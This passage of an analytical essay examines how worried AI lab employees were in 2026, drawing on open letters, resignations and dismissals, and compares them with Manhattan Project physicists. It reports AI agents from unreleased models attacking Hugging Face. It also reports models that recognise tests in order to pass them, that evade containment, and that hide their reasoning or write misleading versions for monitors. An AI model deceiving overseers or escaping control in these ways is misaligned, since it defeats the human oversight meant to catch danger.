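| 0, 1, 2 … 99 | 100 | 49.50 |
| The same, but the person at 1 moves to 2 | 1 | 49.51 |
| The original, but the person at 50 moves to 51 | 50 | 49.51 |
| The second row, then everyone above 0 drops by one | 100 | 48.52 |

A journalist would report that one of the first two laboratories was in revolt and the other had one eccentric, although 99 of the 100 employees are the same in both. An anonymous survey of how worried the employees were might show no difference between the laboratories.

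The last row shows that belief can matter too. If the attack on Hugging Face made everyone slightly more worried, and therefore slightly more willing to sign, a letter that had stalled at one signature could reach 100. The jump in signatures would exaggerate a real change in opinion.

In the model's second laboratory, 100 signatures would be stable if the employees could get there, because each would see 99 other names and nobody needs to see more than that to sign. An organiser could get them there by collecting promises in private and publishing them together. *Pacing the Frontier* came close to this, since it circulated before it appeared with 1,134 names. Nobody had to be the only public signer, and those who were still nervous could sign anonymously.

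Wang (2026) treats this kind of organising as suspicious in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, a hostile investigation in a Stanford student newspaper. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported the letter. Wang traces their leaders and funders to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long regarded AI as a serious danger. The evidence includes past jobs, donations and accounts on the movement's online forum. Wang makes a fair case that committed people helped to time the letter and gather signatures, but gives no reason to think that more than a thousand engineers signed something they didn't believe.

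Earlier activism may also have made employees more willing to speak publicly. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* describes a protest earlier in 2026 in which nearly a thousand employees urged their companies to resist US military pressure to loosen restrictions on AI. By July, anyone unsure whether colleagues would sign a public statement already had an example.

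### Schulman's reason for signing

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination may become necessary. Something is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. A thousand researchers can each believe that AI may need to slow down while thinking the others disagree. If a pollster privately told each of them how many agreed, they would all know the figure, but none could be sure the others had been told, a doubt that a public list of names removes.

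Whether this helps depends on what each company wants. Suppose two laboratories each choose to slow down or race, and the numbers show how good each result is for the laboratory choosing:

| | The other slows | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

Suppose each of two laboratories values both slowing down at 4, racing while the other slows at 3, both racing at 2, and slowing alone at 0. If p is the probability that the other will slow, slowing is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), so slowing is better when p is above two-thirds. A laboratory that gave its rival an even chance of slowing would race, even though both laboratories would prefer that they both slow. If their worry were common knowledge, p could rise enough to change both decisions.

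If racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, which is how Axios describes the real situation. Racing is then the better choice whatever the other laboratory does and however worried both are. The tools requested in the letter would help. If inspectors could detect a company that broke a joint slowdown, and a penalty reduced its payoff by 2, racing alone would again be worth 3. Schulman would also like the laboratories to start designing such mechanisms before the government gets involved.

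The letter's vagueness limits how much becomes common knowledge. Gao now knows that his colleagues think tools for pacing may be needed, and they know that he knows. He still can't tell how many of them share his fear for human survival.

### Did belief change or only speech?

In AI Impacts' anonymous surveys, neither the median nor the mean of researchers' estimates of the danger rose after the open letters of spring 2023. Across the field, public statements therefore seem to have changed more than private beliefs. This evidence is partial, because the signers were a minority and may have become more worried while others became less worried.

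Nothing comparable is available for 2026. The employees had new evidence that summer, and several wrote that the pace of progress had surprised them, so part of the change was probably in what they believed. But under the threshold model, the number of signatures is not a reliable measure of how much their beliefs changed.

People can also hide a lack of worry. Once a chief executive has signed and the company has endorsed the text, an employee who finds the alarm silly may sign to fit in, or at least keep her doubts to herself. About 90 percent of Anthropic's staff were not on the list of signatories on the first evening, so the pressure there can't have been overwhelming.

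### The commercial explanation

Sceptics offer a simpler explanation, that the warnings advertise the companies' products, invite rules that favour large firms and help to sell shares.

Some strong evidence suggests that public warnings about AI can also serve the commercial interests of the people who make them. Musk signed the March 2023 call for a pause in the same month that he incorporated xAI, a competitor to the laboratories he was asking to stop. Warnings have also been hard to tell apart from advertisements. According to Axios, Anthropic revealed in April 2026 that its unreleased Mythos model had found security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. The announcement was worrying, but it also showed off the model's abilities. When Amodei wrote about the dangers of AI in January, Quartz said his essay also read as "a positioning statement".

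Dave Karpf, who has studied technology executives' manifestos for years, makes the most careful version of the charge. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he writes that he believes Amodei's concern is genuine but that it "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions". When Amodei called for a slower pace, Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI, had just had two profitable quarters and was preparing to list its shares, telling investors of a possible $30 trillion market. It did not delay the listing. Karpf adds that Anthropic already does the testing Amodei wants governments to require of everyone, so the rules would cost its rivals more.

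Karpf is also unimpressed by the plan for embedded evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Evaluators with the same skills, working alongside its staff for a fifth of that pay, would eventually apply for jobs at the company they were checking. If they earned as much as the staff, the money would probably have to come from people invested in the company. Banks accept resident supervisors because the law requires them to, and Karpf thinks evaluators without legal force would end up like Arthur Andersen, the accountancy firm that failed to expose fraud at its client Enron.

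Anthropic's position on other rules also fits the charge. Willison notes that it did not join an industry statement defending open-weights models, which anyone can download. Amodei instead called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, the practice of training a cheaper model on a stronger one's answers. This could keep dangerous abilities from spreading and would also protect Anthropic's product from cheap copies. Amodei denies ever advocating a ban on open-weights models.

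The industry also had a political motive, which explains the timing of the September calls better than advertising does. Members of Congress were demanding action weeks before the midterm elections, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to make the most advanced AI illegal. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms.

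The incidents are hard to explain as advertising. It is hard to see OpenAI's admission that its agents had broken into another company as good publicity, and OpenAI could hardly have kept the attack quiet, because Hugging Face had detected it and reported it to the police before OpenAI traced it to its own tests. Investors didn't take the September calls as good news, and AI stocks fell that week, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. OpenAI and Anthropic were not yet listed, so the fall reflects what investors expected for the industry and its suppliers, but both companies hoped to sell shares to the same investors.

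The stock-listing motive fits Anthropic better than OpenAI. Altman announced that weekend that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. He may have had other, less flattering reasons, but the delay was still a sacrifice of the kind Karpf thinks Amodei avoided.

On the complaint that rules favour large firms, Lawfare observes that Amodei repeatedly asks regulators to spare smaller companies that are not working at the frontier. This would help a ten-person start-up, but it would do less for a company just behind the leaders, which would have to meet the full requirements with less revenue to pay for them.

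The history of the warnings also counts against a purely commercial explanation. Amodei was working on AI's risks in 2016, years before Anthropic existed, and Hinton and Bengio give similar warnings without a frontier laboratory to promote. Profit and sincere concern also often lead people to support the same policy. The economist Bruce Yandle observed that Baptists, who disapproved of drink, and bootleggers, who sold it illegally when the shops were shut, both supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. The bootleggers' profits were no evidence that the Baptists were insincere.

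### What signing cost

Giving up money or a career is better evidence of sincerity than words. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a particular engineer is seriously worried. If 50 percent of worried engineers and 40 percent of the others would sign a letter, her signature raises that chance only to 56 percent (0.5 / 0.9). If signing meant giving up so much that only 20 percent of worried engineers and 2 percent of the others would do it, her signature would raise the chance to 91 percent (0.2 / 0.22).

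By this standard the 2024 letter is more convincing, even though it has only 13 names. One signer, Daniel Kokotajlo, had refused to promise OpenAI not to criticise it, although he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth. The signers of the July 2026 letter took a smaller risk, at least at the companies that endorsed the text. Many employees own shares that could lose value in a slowdown, but the letter did not cause one. The 267 people who had signed anonymously by the first day can't have been promoting themselves, but they also risked less.

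For the companies, the costly action would be to slow down. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to do so without waiting for the government, and wrote that otherwise "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". Some sincere people would fail this test, because in a prisoner's dilemma, a company that badly wanted everyone to slow down would still refuse to do it alone.

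It is fairer to judge a company by the steps it can take without giving a rival the lead. The delayed listing is one such step, and the pauses in training that summer were another, though they lasted only weeks. Anthropic promised in September to admit embedded evaluators whatever its rivals did, and by November it had begun working with them. Altman said OpenAI would do the same. He also told reporters that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law before addressing safety, so it has fewer excuses than most companies for failing to act.

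## Resignations, dismissals and reasons for staying

Resigning from a frontier laboratory usually requires a greater sacrifice than signing a letter, so it is better evidence of worry. How much better depends on the person's job and the reason they gave for leaving. A safety researcher who resigns in alarm reveals little about how capability researchers feel.

### Who left and why

OpenAI lost its first large group of worried staff around the end of 2020. Dario Amodei, its vice-president of research, left with several colleagues, and seven former employees founded Anthropic in 2021. They thought OpenAI's leaders put commercial growth above safety, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* (2026). Amodei gave a milder account in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, saying it is unproductive to argue with someone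 else's vision and better to leave with people you trust and pursue your own.

Several of Anthropic's founders were capability researchers. Tom Brown had led the engineering of GPT-3, and Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish had helped discover scaling laws, which predict how much a language model improves with more data and computing power. Others, such as Jack Clark, had worked on policy. Their departure is good evidence that they distrusted OpenAI. Since they all went on to build AI at Anthropic, it does little to show that they thought the technology too dangerous to develop.

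The table lists prominent later departures. Mrinank Sharma and Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, and everyone else left OpenAI.

| Left | Person | Work | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | William Saunders | Safety | OpenAI put new products ahead of safety |
| April 2024 | Daniel Kokotajlo | Governance | He no longer trusted OpenAI to act responsibly as AGI approached |
| May 2024 | Ilya Sutskever, chief scientist | Capability, later safety too | A new project that mattered to him |
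| May 2024 | Jan Leike | Safety | Products had taken priority over safety |
| August 2024 | John Schulman, co-founder | Both | He wanted to concentrate on alignment |
| October 2024 | Miles Brundage | Policy | He wanted independence and freedom to publish |
| Late 2024 | Rosie Campbell | Policy | Influencing the technology's direction had become harder |
| February 2026 | Mrinank Sharma | Safety | The world faced several connected crises, and he wanted to live by his values |
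| February 2026 | Zoë Hitzig | Economics and policy | OpenAI had begun to put advertising in ChatGPT |
| March 2026 | Caitlin Kalinowski | Capability (robotics) | OpenAI's agreement with the US military |
| September 2026 | Jacob Coxon | Capability (training models) | Companies were racing to build self-improving superintelligence |

Sutskever and Leike had led a team that OpenAI set up in 2023 to work out how to control superintelligence. OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of its computing power, but Leike wrote that his researchers had struggled to get enough. Sutskever said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe AGI, then founded a company called Safe Superintelligence. Leike joined Anthropic within two weeks of leaving, and Schulman joined that summer. These moves are clearer evidence of a preference for one employer over another than of fear of AI.

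Until May 2024, former OpenAI staff also had a strong reason not to criticise the company. Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise it or mention that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares, and that he was embarrassed not to have known about the clause that allowed it. Vox then published company documents that contained the clause and carried his signature. Within days OpenAI released most former employees from the promise not to criticise it and said it would not cancel their shares.

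This change protected Kokotajlo's shares, but his refusal to sign is still just as strong evidence that he was sincere, because he had expected to lose them. The dispute also means that a polite farewell from before May 2024 is very weak evidence of what the person thought.

### Jacob Coxon

Coxon, who was 27, had worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of text. Nolan dates his resignation announcement to Monday, while MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) dates it to Tuesday, 8 September. Tuesday is correct, because X encodes the time of posting in each post's identification number, and the number on Coxon's post corresponds to 5.04 p.m. that day in San Francisco.

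In his posts, Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI had not really absorbed what was at stake. He thought staff at Anthropic understood the danger but felt they had to reach superintelligence first because they trusted nobody else to act responsibly. He called this a "hubristic gamble" that a private company should not take alone. He argued that anyone who tries to solve alignment in a hurry should first be extraordinarily confident that there is no better option.

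He did not think the situation was hopeless. He thought the attack on Hugging Face had made agreements between American companies more achievable, though preventing a global race might take a temporary ban on improving models. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that he did not dismiss the companies' safety work as fake. He thought it was too weak for the pressures the companies were under.

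Coxon probably gave up a lot of money. Anthropic was reportedly planning to list its shares about five weeks later, at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. Technology companies usually hand over employees' shares gradually, so someone who leaves after four months seldom keeps many. He said he was leaving the industry altogether, so he was not using the announcement to move to a rival. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, but he could hardly have counted on that.

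### How many were capability researchers

Of the eleven people in the table, four had worked wholly or partly on making AI more capable. Only Coxon said he was leaving because AI might cause a catastrophe. Sutskever and Schulman gave no such reason, and Kalinowski objected to surveillance and autonomous weapons. Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google could count as another, weaker case.

Other leading capability researchers left without mentioning safety. Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, and Bob McGrew, its chief research officer, announced their departures on the same day in September 2024. Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba, two co-founders of xAI, left in the same week as Sharma and Hitzig. Some of these people may have had private worries, but their departures aren't evidence that they did.

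The famous resignations show that people hired to look for danger often concluded that their employers were handling it badly, which is a narrower claim than headlines suggest. Among people who train the models, the resignations include one clear recent case and the more ambiguous example of Anthropic's founders.

Even a long list of capability researchers who resigned over safety would not show that the rate of such resignations had risen. Suppose five of a company's 1,000 employees resign over safety in one year, and ten of its 5,000 do so two years later. Newspapers will report twice as many resignations, although the rate has fallen from five per thousand employees to two.

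The useful figure would be the share of capability researchers who leave each year mainly because they fear a catastrophe, which a company could calculate from confidential exit interviews. The company would also need the same figure for safety researchers and the number of people who left for other reasons, since staff in a fast-growing industry change jobs often. It would also help to know how many people joined because they were worried.

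Kokotajlo told Fortune in August 2024 that OpenAI had once had about 30 people working on AGI safety, and that only about 16 remained. That is a drop of nearly half, though OpenAI had moved some people to other teams, and Kokotajlo was a critic working from memory. Nobody has published a comparable count for the people training the models.

Resignations over the next few years will be even harder to interpret, because Anthropic has now listed its shares. Companies usually stop employees from selling shares for some months after a listing. After that, many employees will be able to afford to leave for the first time. If many resign then, the reason could be worries they already had, their new wealth or both.

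### Speaking up without leaving

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two responses to an organisation that is getting worse. People can leave (exit), or they can complain and try to change it (voice). Loyalty makes them slower to leave and more inclined to try voice first.

Coxon's exit prompted others to speak out more than usual. Evan Hubinger gave his estimate of more than 10 percent within a decade in a public reply to Coxon. He wrote that Coxon was right and that people at Anthropic "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Hubinger's colleague Samuel Marks also agreed with much of what Coxon had written.

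Nolan compares Hubinger's figure with a median of 10 percent from AI Impacts' 2022 survey. The gap is wider than it looks, because the survey question had no deadline and included a permanent loss of human power, while Hubinger gave a figure for everyone dying within ten years. The New Voice of Ukraine understates his view, reporting only that he saw a "nonzero" chance, which would describe almost anyone's opinion.

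Current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind gave similar warnings in videos that Palisade Research, a safety non-profit, collected that month. In The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, Neel Nanda of DeepMind puts the chance of extinction at 10 percent or more and calls this "ridiculously high". Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe of OpenAI describes the laboratories as racing each other more or less blindfolded. But Hubinger, Marks, Nanda and Ceron Uribe all do safety research, so their agreement is weak evidence of what capability researchers think.

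In *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, an OpenAI researcher, apparently Daniel Selsam, describes more than fifteen years of work on AI, most recently on training models with less data. He had expected language models to become ordinary, limited tools, as earlier approaches had after first seeming mysterious. He still thinks they learn much less efficiently than people, but he no longer thinks this makes them safe, because a system can gain power over the world without learning as a person does.

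He mainly fears that models are getting so good at recognising tests that researchers will soon learn almost nothing from testing them. Suppose a researcher thinks a model is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned, and that an aligned model always passes a certain test. If a misaligned model would pass half the time, a pass lowers her estimate of misalignment from 50 to 33 percent. If a misaligned model recognises the test and passes 95 percent of the time, a pass lowers her estimate only to 49 percent. A failure would still prove that the model is misaligned, but failures would be rare.

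Selsam expects misaligned models to look increasingly aligned. This is a reason to worry more as models improve, even if every published test result gets better, but it also makes his view hard to refute. Tests that examine a model's internal workings could help settle the question, provided the model can't disguise those as well.

Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI before leaving in 2021, returned in a formal oversight role. In September 2026 he joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit parent, where he sits on the committee that oversees safety. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimates a 4 percent risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control within a year, and 15 percent within three. He writes that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry is on track to make the risk acceptable.

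The passing of time explains little of the rise from this 4 percent to the 10 percent risk of an AI takeover that he gave in November. His September figures put 11 percentage points of risk in the second and third years, or 5.5 a year, so moving the one-year window forward by ten weeks would raise the estimate only from 4 to about 4.3 percent. He either became more worried that autumn or had a somewhat different event in mind, and he had warned that his numbers were not stable.

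In April 2023 Christiano estimated the chance of an AI takeover at 22 percent, without setting a deadline. A 15 percent risk within three years is compatible with that estimate, so much of his alarm may come from expecting the same danger sooner.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

People can also lose their jobs for speaking up. The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Wang was a programme manager. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate independently.

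OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found that the three dismissed researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company denied the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not say what each person had done.

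*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports the three's own accounts. Korbak said OpenAI told him in person that he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, although "talking to METR was my job". Wang said OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's email. She said the company had given her access for recruiting and then failed to remove it when she asked. Balesni believed OpenAI had dismissed them for putting safety above its short-term interests.

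In a joint letter on 8 October, they denied leaking concerns about how well OpenAI could monitor its Astra model. They asked the company to keep its models easy to monitor and to honour its promise to admit outside evaluators. They also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify giving METR less access.

Both sides could be partly right. An employee can break a real rule while doing what she thinks safety requires, and a company can enforce that rule more strictly against people who annoy it. OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak, and he said he had only shared a safety document with outside researchers after removing anything sensitive. The new letter similarly describes Balesni as careful with confidential details. An independent reviewer with access to the investigation could settle much of the argument. Meanwhile, other employees have to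 guess which conversations are safe, so their silence is now weaker evidence that they are calm.

One solution is to speak anonymously. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be safely released. In tests, these models had been difficult or impossible to contain. Some hid their reasoning completely or wrote a misleading version for the people monitoring them, which is close to what Selsam feared.

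Some insiders thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use. Keeping them internal would protect the public from misuse but do much less to prevent loss of control, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from unreleased models. An Anthropic spokesperson also said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The company said it might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had already delayed training a recent model to improve security. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

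The article gives no figure for "many", and the sources may have contacted a journalist because they were unusually worried. Executives would presumably dispute the sources' claim that they might choose profit over safety. Still, an anonymous source gains no fame and risks dismissal. The article is good evidence that serious fear exists inside both companies, but not of how common it is among the people who build the models.

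### The race as a reason to stay

People who work on something they fear most often defend doing so with the argument Coxon attributed to Anthropic: if a careful company stops, a careless one will build superintelligence instead, so the careful company should try to build it first.

Suppose two companies each choose whether to build superintelligence or stop. Each thinks its own system would have a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and its rival's a 30 percent chance. If both build, each is equally likely to finish first, and haste adds 5 percentage points to the risk. The payoffs are the chance of avoiding catastrophe, as the company making the choice sees it:

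| | The other stops | The other builds |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 100% | 70% |
| Build | 90% | 75% |

If the rival builds, building is better, because it raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 70 to 75 percent. More generally, let p be the company's chance of finishing first, a the risk from its own system, r the risk from its rival's and h the risk that haste adds. When the rival is going to build anyway, the careful company should build if:

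p × (r − a) > h

In the example, p × (r − a) is 0.5 × 20, or 10 points, and h is 5. The argument would fail if haste added more than 10 points of risk. It would also fail if the company were only slightly more careful than its rival. If the company's risk were 25 percent and the rival's 30 percent, building would remove 2.5 points of risk and add 5.

The assumption that the rival will build anyway matters just as much. If the rival stops, the company also does better by stopping, by 100 percent to 90. Let q be the chance that the rival stops. Stopping is then worth 70 + 30q and building is worth 75 + 15q, so the company should stop if q is above one third. A company that treats its rival's decision as fixed may miss this, and the rival may be making the same mistake.

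Companies also tend to think well of themselves. In the example, each believes it is the more careful one, and they can't both be right. Suppose either system would actually have a 20 percent risk if its maker had no competitor, and haste raises the risk to 25 percent when both companies build. Each company thinks that joining the race lowered the risk from 30 to 25 percent, when joining actually raised the risk from 20 to 25 percent.

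OpenAI was founded in 2015 partly because its founders didn't trust Google to develop AGI safely. Anthropic's founders later left OpenAI with a similar worry, and Ilya Sutskever then left to found Safe Superintelligence. Each new company added a competitor, though each may have been more careful than the one before.

Real companies have more than two choices. For example, a company with a six-month lead could spend five months on safety and still finish first. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, told Reuters that the companies overstate how much of the problem is coordination, and that anyone doing something very dangerous should "just slow down". Christiano thinks international coordination is necessary, but says developers can do a lot on their own, such as sharing evidence about risks and improving their safeguards.

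An individual employee's decision has less effect than her company's. If she quits quietly, the company will probably replace her and have almost the same chance of finishing first. Staying therefore adds little to the danger, but also does little to keep a careless rival from winning. Her resignation matters more if it changes what other people expect. Coxon asked researchers who felt that AI was "happening anyway" to call for different conditions. In the game, such calls would help by raising q.

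### Influence, benefits, money and colleagues

Hirschman saw that exit can weaken voice. He noticed that Nigeria's state railways stayed bad even though lorries competed with them. The customers who cared most about good service had switched to lorries, so the railways lost their loudest critics. Losing customers did not force the railways to improve either, because the state covered their losses. The same could happen at a laboratory with generous investors. If its most worried researchers left, managers would hear fewer objections and could still afford to hire replacements.

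That is a fair reason for Hubinger to stay, but it is also an easy excuse, since nobody can observe the disasters an employee claims to have prevented. Hirschman discussed American officials who opposed the Vietnam War but stayed in the government. Their colleagues came to treat them as official dissenters, whose objections they expected and could safely ignore. He thought people are more tempted to stay when an organisation could do more harm, because preventing even a little of it seems important.

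If he was right, worried researchers may become less willing to resign as superintelligence gets closer, so resignations could fall even as worry rises. A researcher who thinks the decisive year is 2040 could leave in 2026 and return before then, while one who thinks it is 2027 may feel that she has to stay.

Some people stay because they expect AI to do enormous good. Executives at both companies cite medical breakthroughs and faster scientific progress, and Selsam calls the prospect of discoveries across the sciences "tantalizing". About 60 million people die each year, roughly 0.7 percent of everyone alive. If superintelligence could prevent all those deaths, delaying it by a year would lead to 60 million deaths. Someone who counted only people alive today should still accept the delay if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than 0.7 percentage points. If they put that chance at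 10 percent, as Nanda does, the delay would have to remove only about a fourteenth of the risk. They could reject the delay if they thought rivals would use the year to catch up and nobody would use it to make AI safer.

Money has a less predictable effect. Shares that an employee receives over several years give her a reason to postpone leaving, but once she can sell them, she can afford to go. Colleagues also influence the decision. In the Palisade videos, staff said that laboratories celebrated the people who built new models more than those who urged caution. Campbell found OpenAI increasingly divided into separate groups before she left, which would make it harder for worried people to find one another.

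A researcher who stays for influence can guard against self-deception by deciding in advance what would make her leave. She might write down that she will resign if the company trains a more powerful model before it can contain the current one, and give the note to a friend outside the industry. If the company does this and she stays, she will at least have to explain to her friend why she changed her mind.

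## Physicists as the atomic bomb neared completion

In the 1940s, physicists built a weapon they feared, because they thought a worse government would otherwise build it first. The Manhattan Project, the American programme that made the first atomic bombs with British and Canadian help, began as a race against Nazi Germany. It succeeded on 16 July 1945 with the Trinity test in New Mexico, three weeks before the bombing of Hiroshima. Its scientists left letters, secret reports and a ballot, so historians can often date their worries to within a few weeks. We can compare this history with AI and other fields by looking at when worry appeared relative to success, who felt it, what set it off and what happened to it afterwards.

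### Szilard's push for secrecy

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, feared atomic bombs before anyone knew how to make one. In 1933 he began looking for a chain reaction that could release the energy inside atomic nuclei. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* reports that Szilard patented his idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in a few countries. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction would not work, and they were right about the mechanisms he was then considering.

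In January 1939 news reached New York that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus, a process called fission. If the neutrons from each fission cause k more fissions on average, the nth generation will have kⁿ fissions. The reaction dies out if k is below 1. If k is 2, the eightieth generation alone splits about half a kilogram of uranium.

Szilard wanted physicists to stop publishing on the subject. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, replied "Nuts!" They had the same evidence, and Szilard later recalled that both of them wanted to be conservative. Fermi thought this meant playing down an unlikely possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions.

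On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a rival team in Paris, warning of bombs that would be dangerous "particularly in the hands of certain governments" (correspondence of Joliot and Szilard). Szilard hoped that fission would release too few neutrons for a chain reaction, but by mid-March experiments at Columbia had found about two per fission. On the night of the discovery, he had little doubt that "the world was headed for grief" (OSTI, *Leo Szilard*).

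Several American and British physicists agreed to delay publication, but Joliot's team refused. They doubted everyone would keep to such a pact and feared losing credit and funding to rivals who published first. A mistaken news report had also led them to think the Americans had already announced the key result. On 22 April the team published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission, which helped start official research programmes in Britain and Germany.

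American physicists accepted secrecy in 1940, as Germany was defeating France. Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley wrote that he would have opposed it six months earlier, but the country was now "essentially on a war basis". A committee of physicists began to screen American papers on fission without a government order. Fermi had already agreed, reluctantly, to withhold his finding that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. German scientists wrongly concluded that carbon would not work and turned to a much scarcer material. Weart thinks that publishing Fermi's result might have changed the course of the war.

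Szilard's worry grew as the science advanced, but he pushed hardest for secrecy more than five years before the Trinity test. His colleagues had known since March 1939 that fission releases about two neutrons, and most of them accepted lasting secrecy only when the war went badly.

### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

In the summer of 1942 Edward Teller asked a small group of theorists at Berkeley whether an atomic explosion could set fire to the atmosphere. He was thinking of nuclear fusion, in which nuclei join and release energy. If the bomb made the air hot enough, nitrogen nuclei might fuse and heat the air around them until the reaction spread across the planet.

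J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the Los Alamos laboratory, took seriously the possibility that an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere, and traveled to Michigan to discuss it with Arthur Compton, head of the project's Chicago laboratory. Meanwhile, Hans Bethe estimated that such a reaction was extremely unlikely. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, point out that nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so physicists could not yet call it impossible.

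The best-known calculation is a Los Alamos report, LA-602, that Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller completed in 1946, a year after Trinity. Hot air gains energy from fusion and loses it as radiation, which escapes because air is transparent to it. They therefore calculated a safety factor:

safety factor = rate of energy loss / rate of energy gain

"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs", a 1946 Los Alamos report, examines whether a nuclear explosion could start a fusion reaction that spreads through the air. It calculates a safety factor, the rate at which the heated air would lose energy divided by the rate at which fusion would produce it. A reaction can spread only if this factor falls below 1. Where the physics was uncertain, the report uses the more dangerous assumption, for example that nitrogen nuclei fuse about as easily as their size allows. The factor still stayed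 above 1 at every temperature, though it fell to about 1.6 at temperatures far beyond the reach of the bombs then planned. The report recommends further work because its argument was complex and lacked good experimental data. In the 1950s, researchers at Oak Ridge measured the fusion rates and found them lower than the report had assumed.

In 1991 Bethe called the idea that an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere "absolute nonsense" and said he had been completely certain at Trinity that it would not happen, as Horgan reports in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Statements from the 1940s were less dismissive. Bethe (1946) told the public that concern about such a chain reaction was "very well taken". In October 1945 Teller wrote to Fermi that the risk had been greater at the first test than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the first test had required physicists to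 extrapolate further from known facts. He added that the danger of a hydrogen bomb lay "in human behavior".

This worry mostly faded as the bomb came closer, because theorists could check it with calculations. Bethe thought Compton stayed anxious because he had not seen these calculations. The writer Pearl Buck later reported that Compton had approved the test after putting the odds of disaster at slightly less than one in three million. Bethe said she had misunderstood Compton, so the figure is poor evidence of how much risk the project accepted.

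### Rotblat's departure and Wilson's meeting

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, had feared an atomic bomb since 1939. According to The Independent, he later wrote that his first reflex was to put it out of his mind, "like a person trying to ignore the first symptoms of a fatal disease". He joined the work on the bomb because he thought the Allies needed one to deter Hitler from using his own.

*Rotblat Account* describes two things that undermined this reason. In March 1944 General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, remarked over dinner at Los Alamos that the project's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union, then an ally. Late that year Rotblat learned that Germany had abandoned its bomb project. He asked to leave and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. By then he expected the war in Europe to end before the bomb was ready, and he reasoned that if the Americans were taking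 so long, the Germans could hardly have got there first. The slow pace of the work therefore did more to persuade him to leave than the fact that it was nearing success.

Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls Rotblat the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would fail to build a bomb. Rotblat said the colleagues who shared his concerns gave several reasons for staying. The most common was curiosity about whether the calculations would prove right. Some wanted to wait for the test before debating the bomb's use. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, or feared for their careers. He thought most scientists had no moral scruples about the work.

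His account is a hard test of the argument that a careful group must build a dangerous technology before a careless one does. Germany, the rival the physicists feared, was no longer a competitor, yet almost all of them kept building the bomb. The war with Japan gave them a reason to continue, but a different one from the reason many of them had joined.

Rotblat's colleagues could not learn from his example, because security officials forbade him to tell them why he was leaving. The officials had a file accusing him of planning to take atomic secrets to the Soviets. He showed that the accusation was false, but he still had to say that he was leaving because he was worried about his wife in Poland.

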